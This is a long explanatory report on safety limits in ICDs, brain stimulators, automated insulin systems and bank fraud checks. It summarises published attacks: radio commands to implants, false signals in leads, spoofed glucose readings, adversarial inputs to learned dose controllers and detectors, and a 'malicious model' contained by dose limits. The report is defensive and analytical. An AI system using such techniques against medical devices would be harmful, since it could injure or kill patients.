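In the Aurora study, which covered patients who received their devices between 2023 and 2025, 7.1% had an inappropriate shock within a year and 5.9% had an appropriate one. A patient with this ICD was therefore at least as likely to get a needless shock in the first year as a needed one. But an appropriate shock can save a life, and shocks ended all 61 of the separate episodes they treated, so these rates don't mean that the device does more harm than good.

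Boersma and colleagues compare their result with those for other types of ICD:

| Position of the lead | Patients with an inappropriate shock within a year |
|---|---|
| Under the breastbone (Aurora) | 7.1% |
| Under the skin, outside the ribs | 2.4–8.7% |
| Inside the heart (single-chamber ICDs, modern settings) | 2.5% to about 5% |

The comparison is rough because the groups differed in age and illness. But sensing is harder with leads outside the heart, because they pick up more signals from muscles and from the heart's upper chambers. In the Aurora study, signals from outside the heart caused 41% of the episodes with inappropriate shocks, and upper-chamber signals that the device counted as extra beats caused 31%.

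Medtronic had added an algorithm called Smart Sense to deal with those extra counts. The overall rate of inappropriate shocks was 9.8% in the earlier trial without it and 7.1% with it. But the rate from extra counts fell only from 3.4% to 2.8%, so most of the improvement probably came from other changes, such as more experienced doctors, better lead placement or a different mix of patients.

Children have had more inappropriate shocks than adults. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, a 14-year study, 22% of patients received at least one. The rate fell markedly after doctors raised the fibrillation threshold, eventually to 230–250 beats a minute, and lengthened the wait before treatment.

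### Letting a conscious patient stop the shock

The wearable defibrillator, a vest for people at temporary risk, sounds an alarm before a shock and lets the wearer hold it back by pressing two buttons, which someone in ventricular fibrillation could not do. In *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk*, 26 of 6,043 patients (0.4%) received a shock they didn't need. In half of those cases, the device had misread the signal and the patient had not pressed the buttons.

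*Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes letting patients confirm or delay an implant's treatment through a phone app. This would suit a slow tachycardia that the patient can tolerate. The device would still have to shock on its own if the patient didn't answer, and an attacker who controlled the phone could delay a shock the patient needed.

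### Published rules in place of a trained model

No defibrillator on the market is publicly known to use a trained model to decide whether to shock. The nearest example is LUX-Dx, an implanted heart monitor. According to Boston Scientific (2023), it first applies ordinary limits on rate and duration, then checks the episode with a decision tree built with machine learning. LUX-Dx only records and reports rhythms, so an error can mislead a doctor but cannot cause a shock. Medtronic checks episodes from its own implanted monitors with neural networks that run on servers, since a report to a doctor can wait.

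Manufacturers explain their defibrillators' detection rules to doctors in public documents, so an attacker doesn't need to extract them from a device. Boston Scientific's *Reference Guide* has sections on rate zones, the tests that distinguish rhythms, charge time and the second check of the rhythm before a shock. An attacker would still want to know the particular patient's settings. But a signal that imitates very fast fibrillation would trigger detection under almost any settings, so the hard part is getting that signal into the lead.

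### False signals in the leads

A lead can act as an antenna and pick up an electrical signal from a nearby transmitter. Foo Kune and colleagues tested this on a pacemaker and three ICDs. To stop the devices from pacing, they transmitted signals that the devices registered as the heart beating on its own. To cause a shock, they played back a recording of a real patient's fibrillation. They used a roughly 10-watt amplifier connected to a simple wire antenna.

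| Device | Greatest distance for stopping pacing, in air | For causing a shock, in air | For stopping pacing, in a body-like medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medtronic Adapta (pacemaker) | 1.40 m | Not applicable | 3 cm |
| Medtronic InSync Sentry | 1.57 m | 1.67 m | 5 cm in salt water, 8 cm in a synthetic body |
| Boston Scientific Cognis 100-D | 1.34 m | No shock | Not tested |
| St. Jude Promote | 0.68 m | No shock | Not tested |

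The 3 and 5 cm results came from tests with only the lead tips in salt water. When the team submerged the devices and leads completely, it could not stop any of the four from pacing, and it never caused a shock in salt water. The synthetic body had artificial tissue and a partial heart with salt water flowing through it, but the team made only two measurements there. The results suggest that the body protects well against a weak transmitter, though Foo Kune and colleagues expected a stronger one to reach further.

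The stages add some protection against a false shock, because the attacker has to keep up the false signal from a few centimetres away while the device counts, charges and checks again, which takes perhaps 15 seconds in all. The stages don't protect a patient who depends on a pacemaker for every beat, because a device that mistakes the false signal for heartbeats stops pacing at once.

Foo Kune and colleagues also proposed a check that relies on heart muscle being unable to beat again for a fraction of a second after each beat. The device could trigger a beat with a pacing pulse and monitor the interval that follows. Any beats it registers in that interval cannot come from the heart, so the device can ignore the signal. An attacker who knows about the check would have to detect each test pulse and pause the false signal in time, which is much harder than playing a recording.

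### Radio commands and security updates

All these stages check what the device senses, so an attacker who can send it commands bypasses them. Doctors adjust an ICD by radio with a machine called a programmer. In *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin and colleagues (2008) used an oscilloscope and a software-controlled radio to work out part of the radio protocol of an ICD introduced in 2003. They then sent the device their own commands from a few centimetres away.

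Denning, Kohno and Fu (2008) report in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* that the attacks could reveal the patient's name and diagnosis, turn off treatment, and make the device induce fibrillation. The last attack misused a normal function, since doctors sometimes induce fibrillation after implanting an ICD to check that its shock works. An attacker who turned off treatment and then induced fibrillation could kill the patient without fooling any detection rule.

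In *Hacking Medical Devices*, Schneier quotes the researchers as saying that they knew of no patient harmed by such an attack and that the risk was low. They did not want anyone to refuse an ICD because of their work.

Similar weaknesses remained in much newer devices. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a software update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers that someone nearby could have reprogrammed by radio. Patients had to visit a clinic to get it, and the FDA put the chance of the update disabling the pacemaker completely at 0.003%, or about 14 pacemakers if every patient had the update. In 2019 US authorities warned that the radio protocol in many Medtronic ICDs did not check who was sending a command. An attacker had to be nearby while the radio was on, and outside a clinic it was on only briefly. Medtronic began releasing fixes in 2020.

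### The magnet as an override

Most ICDs stop detecting dangerous rhythms while a strong magnet lies over them, and start again when someone removes it. Their pacing continues as before. If a broken lead makes an ICD shock a conscious patient again and again, an ambulance crew can tape a magnet to the patient's chest and end the shocks within seconds. The crew doesn't need a password or the name of the manufacturer. Pacemakers usually respond to a magnet by pacing at a fixed rate, whatever the heart is doing.

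Because the magnet control is so simple, other magnets can also trigger it. In 2021 doctors in Michigan reported that an iPhone 12, which contains a ring of magnets, suspended a patient's ICD when held over the chest. The FDA advises people to keep such phones at least 15 cm from an implant. Distance works well because a small magnet's field weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so it is about 420 times weaker at 15 cm than at 2 cm.

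The only harm an attacker can do with a magnet is to stop an ICD from treating a dangerous rhythm that starts while the magnet is in place. A magnet cannot make the device give a shock. Some manufacturers let doctors change or disable the magnet response, which removes this risk but also prevents ambulance crews from using a magnet to stop needless shocks. Since needless shocks are far more common than attacks, most patients are probably better off keeping the magnet response.

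### Brain stimulators that act hundreds of times a day

An ICD waits before giving a shock because shocks are painful and can do harm, but some brain implants have much less reason to wait. The RNS System, which the FDA approved in 2013 for epilepsy that drugs do not control, sits in the skull and records electrical activity through one or two leads placed where seizures start. When it detects a pattern the patient's doctor marked as suspicious, it sends a burst of weak pulses within a fraction of a second.

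A burst of stimulation often lasts 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, and patients generally do not feel it. A patient may get 1,000 or more bursts a day, which add up to a few minutes. Most of the patterns that trigger a burst would never have become a seizure, so most bursts are unnecessary by an ICD's standards. Doctors accept this because waiting until a seizure was certain would mean treating it only once it was established. In the sham-controlled trial of 191 patients behind the approval, seizures fell by 38% in patients who received stimulation and by 17% in patients whose stimulation was off.

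The risk of tissue damage depends largely on how much charge each pulse delivers per area of electrode. For a current *I*, a pulse width *w* and an electrode area *A*, the charge density is

*I* × *w*/*A*.

A pulse of 3 mA lasting 160 microseconds, through an electrode of 0.08 cm², delivers 6 microcoulombs per cm², which is below a common safety limit of 30 for deep brain stimulation. The doctor sets the current and pulse width. The device gives at most five bursts in response to one episode, and the doctor can also limit the number per day, so even if an input kept triggering the detector, both each burst and the total would be capped.

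Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease adjusts the treatment instead of starting and stopping it. The FDA approved Medtronic's version in February 2025. The implant measures brain waves that tend to become stronger when the patient is stiff and slow, and raises or lowers the current in response. The doctor sets the thresholds and the minimum and maximum current for each patient. If the device misreads the signal, the patient may become stiffer or have side effects such as unwanted movements, but the current stays within those limits.

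These limits apply even if an attacker manipulates the sensed signal, just as a cap on braking applies whatever the camera detects. However, someone who can reprogram the implant by radio can change the limits, because the doctor sets them over the same connection.

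## Dose limits in automated insulin delivery

Like a brain stimulator, an insulin pump can act hundreds of times a day within limits that a doctor or the user sets. But a dose of insulin can't be taken back and keeps working for hours, whereas a burst of current ends in a fraction of a second.

### The control loop

Insulin moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas stops making it, so people with the disease must take it for life. An automated system handles part of the dosing. A thin sensor under the skin estimates glucose about every five minutes and sends the estimate by radio to a controller, a program that forecasts glucose and chooses a dose. A worn pump then delivers fast-acting insulin through a small tube under the skin. It gives a steady trickle, called *basal* insulin, and larger single doses, called *boluses*, to cover meals and correct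 high glucose.

Doctors in the United States measure glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and generally want it between 70 and 180. If it is at 100 and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, a straight-line forecast puts it at 70 in 15 minutes. The controller can reduce or stop the basal insulin now, but insulin it gave earlier will keep lowering glucose.

The Omnipod 5 algorithm runs on the pump that the user wears because the loop has to keep running without a connection, according to a clearance letter and summary from the FDA (2025). *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental system whose low-glucose alerts were originally in a separate app that received its data through the cloud. The alerts stopped when one participant went canoeing and lost the internet connection, so the team moved them into the program that controls the pump.

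### Why caution usually means less insulin

According to Venugopalan and colleagues, too much insulin can kill a person within hours and too little within days. Severe *hypoglycaemia* (low blood glucose) causes confusion, seizures and unconsciousness, and someone who is asleep or unconscious can't eat the sugar that would reverse it.

The pump can also add insulin much faster than it can compensate for an overdose. If a user's basal rate is 1 unit an hour, the pump can deliver 3 extra units in minutes, but stopping the basal insulin withholds only 1 unit an hour. When the right dose is uncertain, it is therefore usually better for the controller to give less and wait for the next reading.

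Giving less insulin is safe only for a while. Pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so if delivery stops completely, acids called ketones can build up to a dangerous level within several hours. A system that stops the pump whenever anything looks odd would reduce the risk of an overdose but could cause this buildup.

### Limits on rate, active insulin and automatic corrections

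The simplest limit is a maximum delivery rate. *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy* describes a controller that can deliver at most four times the basal rate during the day. A rate limit restricts how quickly an error can deliver excess insulin, but the total excess can still grow in proportion to how long the error lasts.

A limit on *active insulin*, also called insulin on board, takes account of earlier doses. The controller estimates how much of the insulin it has given has yet to act. The pregnancy controller then calculates how much active insulin the current reading justifies:

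(*G* − *G*_target)/*CF*,

where *G* is the glucose reading, *G*_target the desired level and *CF* the correction factor, which is how far one unit lowers glucose. If the user already has that much active insulin, the controller may give only the basal dose. Otherwise it may add the difference.

A limit that is right for the night can be too tight after a meal, when the body needs far more insulin. In *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020) adjust the limit in real time, with different strategies for fasting and for the hours after eating. Such a limit can also be enforced outside a learned model. *An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* pairs a learned dose calculator with a layer that raises the glucose target as active insulin approaches its maximum, which makes the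 controller suspend delivery.

Suspending insulin delivery is the oldest automatic action. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* traces it to Medtronic's Paradigm Veo, sold outside the United States from 2009, which stopped basal insulin for up to two hours when the sensor reading fell too low. Newer systems also suspend delivery when they predict low glucose. The controller in *Dynamic Insulin Basal Needs Estimation and Parameters Adjustment in Type 1 Diabetes* also has a fixed glucose threshold, below which it stops insulin regardless of the forecast.

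Automatic correction boluses need tighter conditions because they deliver more insulin at once. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G gives one only if its automatic basal delivery has already been at the maximum, the sensor reads above 6.7 mmol/L (about 120 mg/dL), and the calculated correction is more than a tenth of the maximum insulin limit. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* adds that users can switch these corrections off, and that the exercise setting prevents them. The 780G's displayed active insulin counts boluses but not basal insulin, so a user checking it would not see extra insulin that the system delivered by raising the basal rate.

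When sensor data stop arriving, a controller can fall back on a dose that does not depend on them. After 20 minutes without data, the Omnipod 5 gives no more than the user's preprogrammed basal insulin, according to a clearance summary on Innolitics, a site that collects FDA device documents. This fallback works well when readings are missing, but the system stays in its normal mode when a reading is false.

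### One hour of falsely high readings

This example shows how much the limits matter. Its parameters are illustrative, and a real user's could differ several-fold. The basal rate is 1 unit an hour, one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the target is 110 mg/dL. The user's glucose is steady at 110, with no active insulin beyond the basal supply, but the sensor sticks at 160 for an hour. This error of 50 mg/dL is similar in size to the biases of 32 and 64 that *KnowSafe* (2023) added to glucose readings in simulated attacks.

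At a glucose reading of 160, the correction is (160 − 110)/50 = 1 unit. A badly designed or manipulated controller that ignored its earlier doses would order that unit at each of the hour's 12 readings. A rate limit of four times basal allows 4 units in the hour, 3 more than the basal dose. If active insulin is also limited to 1 unit, the controller gives 0.25 units above basal in each of the first four five-minute periods, then returns to the basal rate.

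| | No limits | Rate limit only | Rate and active-insulin limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra insulin after one hour | 12 units | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Fall in glucose that this insulin could cause | 600 mg/dL | 150 mg/dL | 50 mg/dL |
| Suspension needed to withhold the same amount | 12 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |

The first two falls are larger than the user's starting level of 110 mg/dL, so the simple rule no longer gives a possible glucose level. Either fall would mean severe hypoglycaemia unless someone intervened. With both limits, glucose would fall towards 60 mg/dL, which is low but much easier to treat. If the sensor recovers after the hour, the pump can suspend basal insulin and offset most of that fall.

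The table does not account for insulin that the body uses up during the hour. If the body uses up active insulin at a rate of a quarter per hour, the controller can replace it, and the extra dose under both limits rises from 1 unit to about 1.2.

The limit on active insulin depends on the same false reading as the dose. If the sensor sticks at 300 instead of 160, the formula allows 3.8 units, so during the first hour only the rate limit restrains the pump. An attacker who controls the reading can raise the active insulin limit by reporting a higher number and get around the rate limit by continuing for longer. A fixed maximum on automatic insulin over several hours would hold in both cases, but it would also leave some people with high glucose for longer, for instance after a meal they forgot to enter.

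### Attacks on glucose forecasters

Research on attacks has concentrated on learned models that forecast glucose. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical attacker who intercepts the Bluetooth link between the sensor and a phone. The attacker can change glucose readings and see the user's meals and doses, but doesn't know the model's weights. They aim to cause a falsely high forecast that leads to an overdose.

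The team attacked a published forecasting network because the commercial dosing app they wanted to study uses a confidential algorithm. They used recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes in the public OhioT1DM dataset. The table shows how often each patient's forecast became high, with the patients most resistant to the attack listed first.

| True state | Success when fasting | Success after a meal |
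|---|---|---|
| Normal glucose | 67–100% | 44–98% |
| Low glucose | 72–100% | 28–100% |

The attacker could replace readings with any value from 125 to 499 mg/dL when the patient was fasting, and from 180 to 499 mg/dL after a meal, which makes these rates less alarming than they seem. A forecaster given a reading of 250 mg/dL should predict high glucose, and a fixed formula would also order insulin, so much of the result shows what false data do to any controller. The study did not simulate a pump or a patient, so it does not estimate how far glucose would have fallen.

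Two later studies used these attacks to train anomaly detectors, programs that flag unusual readings before the forecaster uses them. Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, extended the test to all 12 patients in the dataset and found that a detector could catch more attacks if trained only on the patients whose forecasts were hardest to manipulate. In the system they modelled, the user approves each dose before the pump delivers it, but this safeguard is absent while the user is asleep.

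*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) added white-box attacks, including one that could change glucose readings by at most 20 mg/dL. With the paper's training method, the share of attacks that detectors caught across glucose data and two hospital datasets rose by an average of 16.2% for black-box attacks and 3.9% for white-box attacks. But the paper's attacker does not know about the detector or try to avoid it, while someone who had extracted both models could try to.

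The detectors would also need a very low false-alarm rate. Elnawawy and colleagues assumed attacks in half of the data when they set their detectors, but a real user might never face one. With 288 readings a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about three false alarms daily. If each alarm stopped insulin delivery, the detector could cause more harm than the attacks.

### Attacks on learned controllers

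Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *ReLUSyn*, attacked a network that sets the insulin dose directly. Its inputs are the last 37 glucose readings and insulin values, about three hours of data. Two other networks estimate the lowest and highest safe dose. The attacker knows the weights and tries to push the dose to just below the upper limit, where no alarm goes off.

The network consists of straight-line pieces, so the team could write it as a set of linear equations and yes-or-no choices. They then used a standard solver, rather than a gradient, to search for the smallest change to the inputs that raises the dose by a chosen amount. If no such change exists within the permitted range, the solver can prove it, so a manufacturer could use the same method to check a small controller before selling it.

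Changing one input worked in 342 of 15,170 attempts (2.3%), and changing two worked in 4,944 of 553,705 (0.9%). Changing all 74 worked every time. The average search took less than a second, so an attacker could try many combinations between readings. The paper uses inconsistent units and simulates no patient, so its results can't be used to estimate the effect on glucose.

Kashyap and colleagues warn that many small overdoses could add up to a lethal one. A limit on each dose would not prevent that, but a limit on active insulin would restrict the total if the attacker could not falsify the glucose reading or the record of past doses. In this attack, the attacker may change that record, among other inputs, so the pump should keep its own.

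The most direct evidence that dose limits work comes from Venugopalan and colleagues, who assumed an attacker had complete control of the model. They tested 21 simulated patients in an FDA-approved simulator and set the learned model to request ten times the dose it would normally calculate. A simple controller ran alongside it as a safe reference, an arrangement related to the simplex design. The learned model could deliver at most three hours' worth of basal insulin more than the reference.

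| Controller | Average time at 70–180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Learned model, correct doses | 88.4% |
| Learned model, correct doses, with the limit | 86.8% |
| Simple controller alone | 82.5% |
| Learned model, tenfold doses | 0% |
| Learned model, tenfold doses, with the limit | 78.2% |

Without the limit, the simulated patients spent all their time below 70 mg/dL, which would probably kill a real patient. With it, their time in range stayed above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. The limit reduced time in range under the honest model by less than two percentage points. This is strong evidence, within a simulator, that a simple rule can contain a malicious model.

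The result assumes the sensor is accurate, because falsely high readings would raise both the simple controller's dose and the permitted range. Another check, from Venugopalan and colleagues, stops insulin when glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected. It would not catch a sensor stuck at a high value, because the readings would show too small a fall to trigger it.

None of these studies involved an attack on a marketed automated insulin system, although Venugopalan and colleagues connected a commercial Omnipod DASH pump to a stuffed animal and altered the software that sends commands to the pump. Their monitor detected every added, changed or missing command, but they were testing their own defence. The 2024 Bluetooth study reported no known real attack on a glucose management system.

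Extraction is also less useful here than against a car's camera system. As of 2024, according to Venugopalan and colleagues, no automated insulin system used a deep neural network, and several control programs were open source. That may change, since researchers are testing learned controllers and language models on simulated patients, as *DiabAgent* (2026) describes. For now, an attacker gains more from access to the sensor data or the pump's radio. In 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could wirelessly change the settings of certain older Medtronic pumps and make them deliver too much insulin.

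### False readings without an attacker

In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they gave readings lower than the true level. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. The FDA put the recall in its most serious class on 4 February.

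The fault affected about 3 million sensors, according to HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths*. There was roughly one reported serious injury for every 3,500 affected sensors. When just over 700 serious injuries had been reported, about 60 of them had occurred in the United States, and no deaths had been reported there.

A falsely low reading can lead people to eat sugar they don't need or to skip insulin. An automated pump could likewise suspend delivery while the user's glucose climbs. No limit on overdosing would prevent this, and a rule that stops delivery below a fixed glucose threshold would require it. The FDA notice does not separate people with automated pumps from those who chose their own doses, so the figures measure the harm of false readings in general.

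Abbott had recalled other Libre 3 sensors in 2024 for the opposite fault, falsely high readings. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring CGM Sensor Recall* warned that these could lead to severe hypoglycaemia. Cardiovascular Business' *Safety update* (2024) reported two injuries and no deaths. Because the 2024 fault affected only a small number of sensors, the difference in harm does not show that high readings are safer.

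Pumps can also withhold insulin by mistake even when the glucose reading is right. Some Tandem Mobi pumps detect a blockage that isn't there, stop delivery, and wait for the user to acknowledge the alarm and restart treatment. By 28 October 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with this fault, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Someone who sleeps through the alarm may get no insulin for the rest of the night. The lack of deaths fits the view that too little insulin usually leaves more time for rescue than too much, but the injuries show that stopping delivery by default can also do harm.

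One version of Tandem's Control-IQ+ insulin-dosing software could misjudge the glucose trend after a gap in sensor data if the reading before or after the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump could then deliver too much or too little insulin, according to a copy of the recall entry on ItsRecalled. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* records another defect that could trigger an unexpected correction bolus in pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor.

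### The FDA's special controls

The FDA regulates the controller as a device separate from the sensor and pump, so that a user can combine products from different makers. It calls this type of device an *interoperable automated glycemic controller*. The FDA (2022) wrote the conditions for selling one, known as special controls, into a regulation numbered 21 CFR 862.1356, based on an authorisation from December 2019. They include the following:

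| Subject | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Provide clinical data for the intended users, and show in a study that they can use the device safely |
| Connected devices | Specify how well sensors, pumps and the hardware running the controller must perform, and ensure that they do |
| Lost connections | Show that treatment stays safe when a connection fails and when it returns |
| Communication | Authenticate connected devices and send data securely and accurately |
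| Unexpected data | Keep the controller safe when it receives data outside the specified bounds |
| Hazards | Trace every hazard to a safety measure and test that measure in the final design |
| Records | Store commands, malfunctions, alarms and connection events |

The regulation sets no maximum dose and no limit on active insulin. Each maker chooses its own limits and has to justify them. That makes sense for a drug whose correct dose varies so much between a small child and a large adult, but two approved controllers may then respond quite differently to the same false reading. Approved controllers can also still have faults, such as the Control-IQ+ error after a data gap, a situation that the rule on lost connections specifically covers.

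When the FDA authorised the first such controller, it acknowledged that wrong doses could still occur, including through "exploitation of cybersecurity vulnerabilities", MobiHealthNews reported. The requirement to handle unexpected data helps against a reading of 5,000 mg/dL but does little against a false reading of 160 mg/dL, because that value is plausible.

The controller may normally take glucose readings only from sensors that meet a companion regulation, 21 CFR 862.1355. In the accuracy study for such a sensor, no reading above 180 mg/dL may coincide with a true level below 70, and no reading below 70 with a true level above 180. A sensor that meets this requirement made none of these most dangerous errors in the study, but a faulty batch made years later still could. The study also does not cover readings that someone changes after they leave the sensor. Protection against such tampering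 depends on the secure connection and, if the connection fails, on the dose limits.

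## Reversible blocks against fraud and scams

Money that has reached a fraudster is often very hard to recover, but a bank can hold a payment before it leaves and release it later if it proves genuine. A mistaken hold delays the payment but doesn't lose the customer any money.

Software checks for fraud in three settings. When someone pays by card, a model on the bank's or card network's servers scores the payment in a fraction of a second. Banks also score instant transfers on their servers, and the whole transfer has to arrive within seconds. Some phones and browsers use a model on the device to look for the scam itself, often before the victim tries to pay. This last setting is the only one where a fraudster can get a copy of the model by buying the product.

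### What the phone decides by itself

Google's Scam Detection analyses phone calls as they happen. According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, all the processing takes place on the phone. Pixel 9 and later phones use Gemini Nano, a small language model, and older ones use other machine-learning models. If a scam seems likely, the phone shows a notification, makes a sound and vibrates. The user can end the call or tap "Not a scam". Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* gives the example of a caller who asks for payment in gift cards to complete a delivery.

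The feature is off by default. When it is on, it beeps at the start of a call and every few minutes to notify the other person, so a scammer also knows it is running. It never runs on calls with the user's contacts, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*.

Google's other protections divide the work between the device and its servers in different ways:

| Protection | What decides | Where | Action |
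|---|---|---|---|
| Scam Detection for calls | Learned model | Phone | Warns |
| Verified financial calls | Check with the bank's app | Phone | Ends the call |
| Settings lock during calls with unknown contacts | Fixed rule | Phone | Blocks the change |
| Chrome's check for scam pages | Learned model, then Google's Safe Browsing service | Device, then server | Shows a warning page |
| Live threat detection for apps | Learned model, sometimes followed by a review at Google | Phone, then server | Warns or disables the app |
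| Enhanced protection in Google Messages | Larger learned models | Server, if the user opts in | Warns |

On calls, the learned model only warns, while simple checks do the blocking. Google's *What’s New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) describes verified financial calls, in which Android responds to a call that appears to come from a participating bank by checking with that bank's app on the phone. If the app confirms that the bank isn't calling, Android hangs up. Sharma (2026), in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, describes a settings lock. During a call with an unknown contact, users can't turn off Google's malware scanner or give an app accessibility access, which would let it read and control the screen. In December 2026 Google added developer options to the locked settings.

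Browsers have enough time to consult a server, because a victim needs a minute or more to read a fake virus alert and call the number on it. According to Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, Chrome runs Gemini Nano on a page that behaves suspiciously, for example by locking the keyboard. The model extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose, and Safe Browsing uses them to reach the final verdict. Running the model on the device helps because the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes, and some sites show Google's crawlers a harmless version. Chrome sends these signals only for users who have chosen Enhanced Protection.

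Apps get a similar two-stage check. SecurityWeek reports that Google's scanner can send a suspicious app to Google for review, then warn the user or disable the app. For text messages, Google is moving some of the analysis off the phone. *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an opt-in setting that sends conversations with unknown senders to larger models in the cloud, in an encrypted space that Google says its own staff cannot access.

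Microsoft's Edge browser has a comparable tool that runs a vision model on the computer to recognise fake full-screen alerts. When it detects one, Edge leaves full-screen mode, stops the sound and shows a warning with a small picture of the page. A user who thinks the page is harmless can return to it, so a false alarm delays them by a few seconds.

### The ten-second deadline for instant transfers

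Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient within 10 seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order. If the sender's bank gets no confirmation in that time, it must immediately restore the sender's account. Banks in euro countries have had to accept these transfers since 9 January 2025 and offer to send them since 9 October 2025.

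A model can check a transfer within ten seconds, but a person can't. According to the regulation's preamble, banks that screened every transfer against sanctions lists flagged a very large number, most of which turned out to be innocent. They couldn't investigate flagged instant transfers in time, so they rejected them. Lawmakers responded by requiring banks to check their customers against the lists at least once a day and to stop screening individual instant transfers for this purpose. That moves the slow work outside the ten seconds, but it wouldn't work for most fraud, because the payment itself is usually what's suspicious.

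Another check takes place before the customer authorises the transfer. The bank compares the recipient's name with the account number and warns the customer if they don't match. This helps when a fraudster has swapped the account number on an invoice, but it helps less when the victim believes a story about why the name is different.

Customers can also ask their bank to cap instant transfers, per payment or per day. The cap applies regardless of the fraud model's score. But the law lets customers raise it at any time before a payment, with immediate effect, so a scammer on the phone can talk a victim through raising it. A waiting period for increases would help, but the law seems to rule one out.

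EU member states adopted a new package of payment rules on 29 October 2026, according to Radiocor's *Ue*, and the regulation in it will take effect in stages 18 to 21 months after publication. A parliamentary committee approved the rules on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026)). Banks will have to monitor instant transfers in real time, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

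### Four business days to investigate in the UK

British law normally requires a payment to arrive by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, although most British transfers take seconds. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud has been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days, which gives an employee time to call the customer or contact the police.

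*Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, sets out the conditions for delaying a payment. The bank needs reasonable grounds, with an objective basis in fact, to suspect that someone other than the payer has been dishonest, and it has until the end of the next business day to establish those grounds. An unusual payment is a reason to make enquiries but isn't necessarily suspicious. A high score from a model that mainly detects departures from a customer's habits would therefore probably not justify the full delay without further evidence.

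The delay may last no longer than the investigation needs. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and pay any interest or charges the delay directly causes, such as a late fee on a credit card. The bank doesn't have to compensate for wider losses, such as a missed investment.

Some firms worried about delays to genuine purchases. A shop that hasn't been paid may assume the customer cancelled and not send the goods, then receive the payment days later. But a delay can work where a refusal would fail, because it gives the bank time to try to change the victim's mind. Respondents told the FCA that a victim who trusts the scammer may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank.

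### Choosing between allowing, warning, asking, holding and declining

Suppose a customer wants to transfer €1,000 and the bank's model puts the probability of fraud at 3%. If the bank allows a fraudulent transfer, the money is gone. Assume that declining a genuine transfer costs €20 in staff time and lost goodwill.

If the bank has only these two options, the threshold rule for braking applies. The bank should decline when the probability of fraud is above 20/(20 + 1,000), or about 2%. It would decline this transfer, even though 97 out of 100 such transfers are genuine.

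The bank also has milder options. It can show a warning, ask a pointed question ("Did someone on the phone tell you to make this payment?"), or hold the money for two hours while an employee calls. If *p* is the probability of fraud, *L* the amount, *h* the cost of the step itself and *s* the share of frauds it stops, the expected cost is

*h* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × *L*.

The costs and success rates in the table are invented for illustration.

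| Action | Cost of the step | Frauds stopped | Expected cost at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | €0 | 0% | €30.00 |
| Warn | €0.50 | 30% | €21.50 |
| Ask again | €1 | 50% | €16.00 |
| Hold and call | €5 | 80% | €11.00 |
| Decline | €20 if the payment is genuine | 100% | €19.40 |

The hold costs less than allowing or declining the payment because it stops most of the fraud and delays genuine payments only a little. With these numbers, the cheapest action is to allow the payment when the chance of fraud is below about 0.17%, warn up to 0.25%, ask again up to 1.3%, hold up to 6.8% and decline above that.

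The result depends on the phone call giving the bank new information. If the scammer has coached the victim to reassure the bank, and the call stops only 30% of frauds, the hold costs €26 and declining is cheaper.

The best choice also depends on who bears the loss. In Ireland, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in payment fraud losses in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). For a bank that bears only a quarter of each loss, asking again would be the cheapest option at €4.75, compared with €6.50 for holding the payment, but customers would be better off with the hold.

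Some laws shift more of the loss to banks. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims who were tricked into making a transfer themselves. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026), a bank must immediately refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent. It can try to recover the money from the customer afterwards. The new EU package would add refunds for victims of callers who pose as their bank.

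### False declines and ignored warnings

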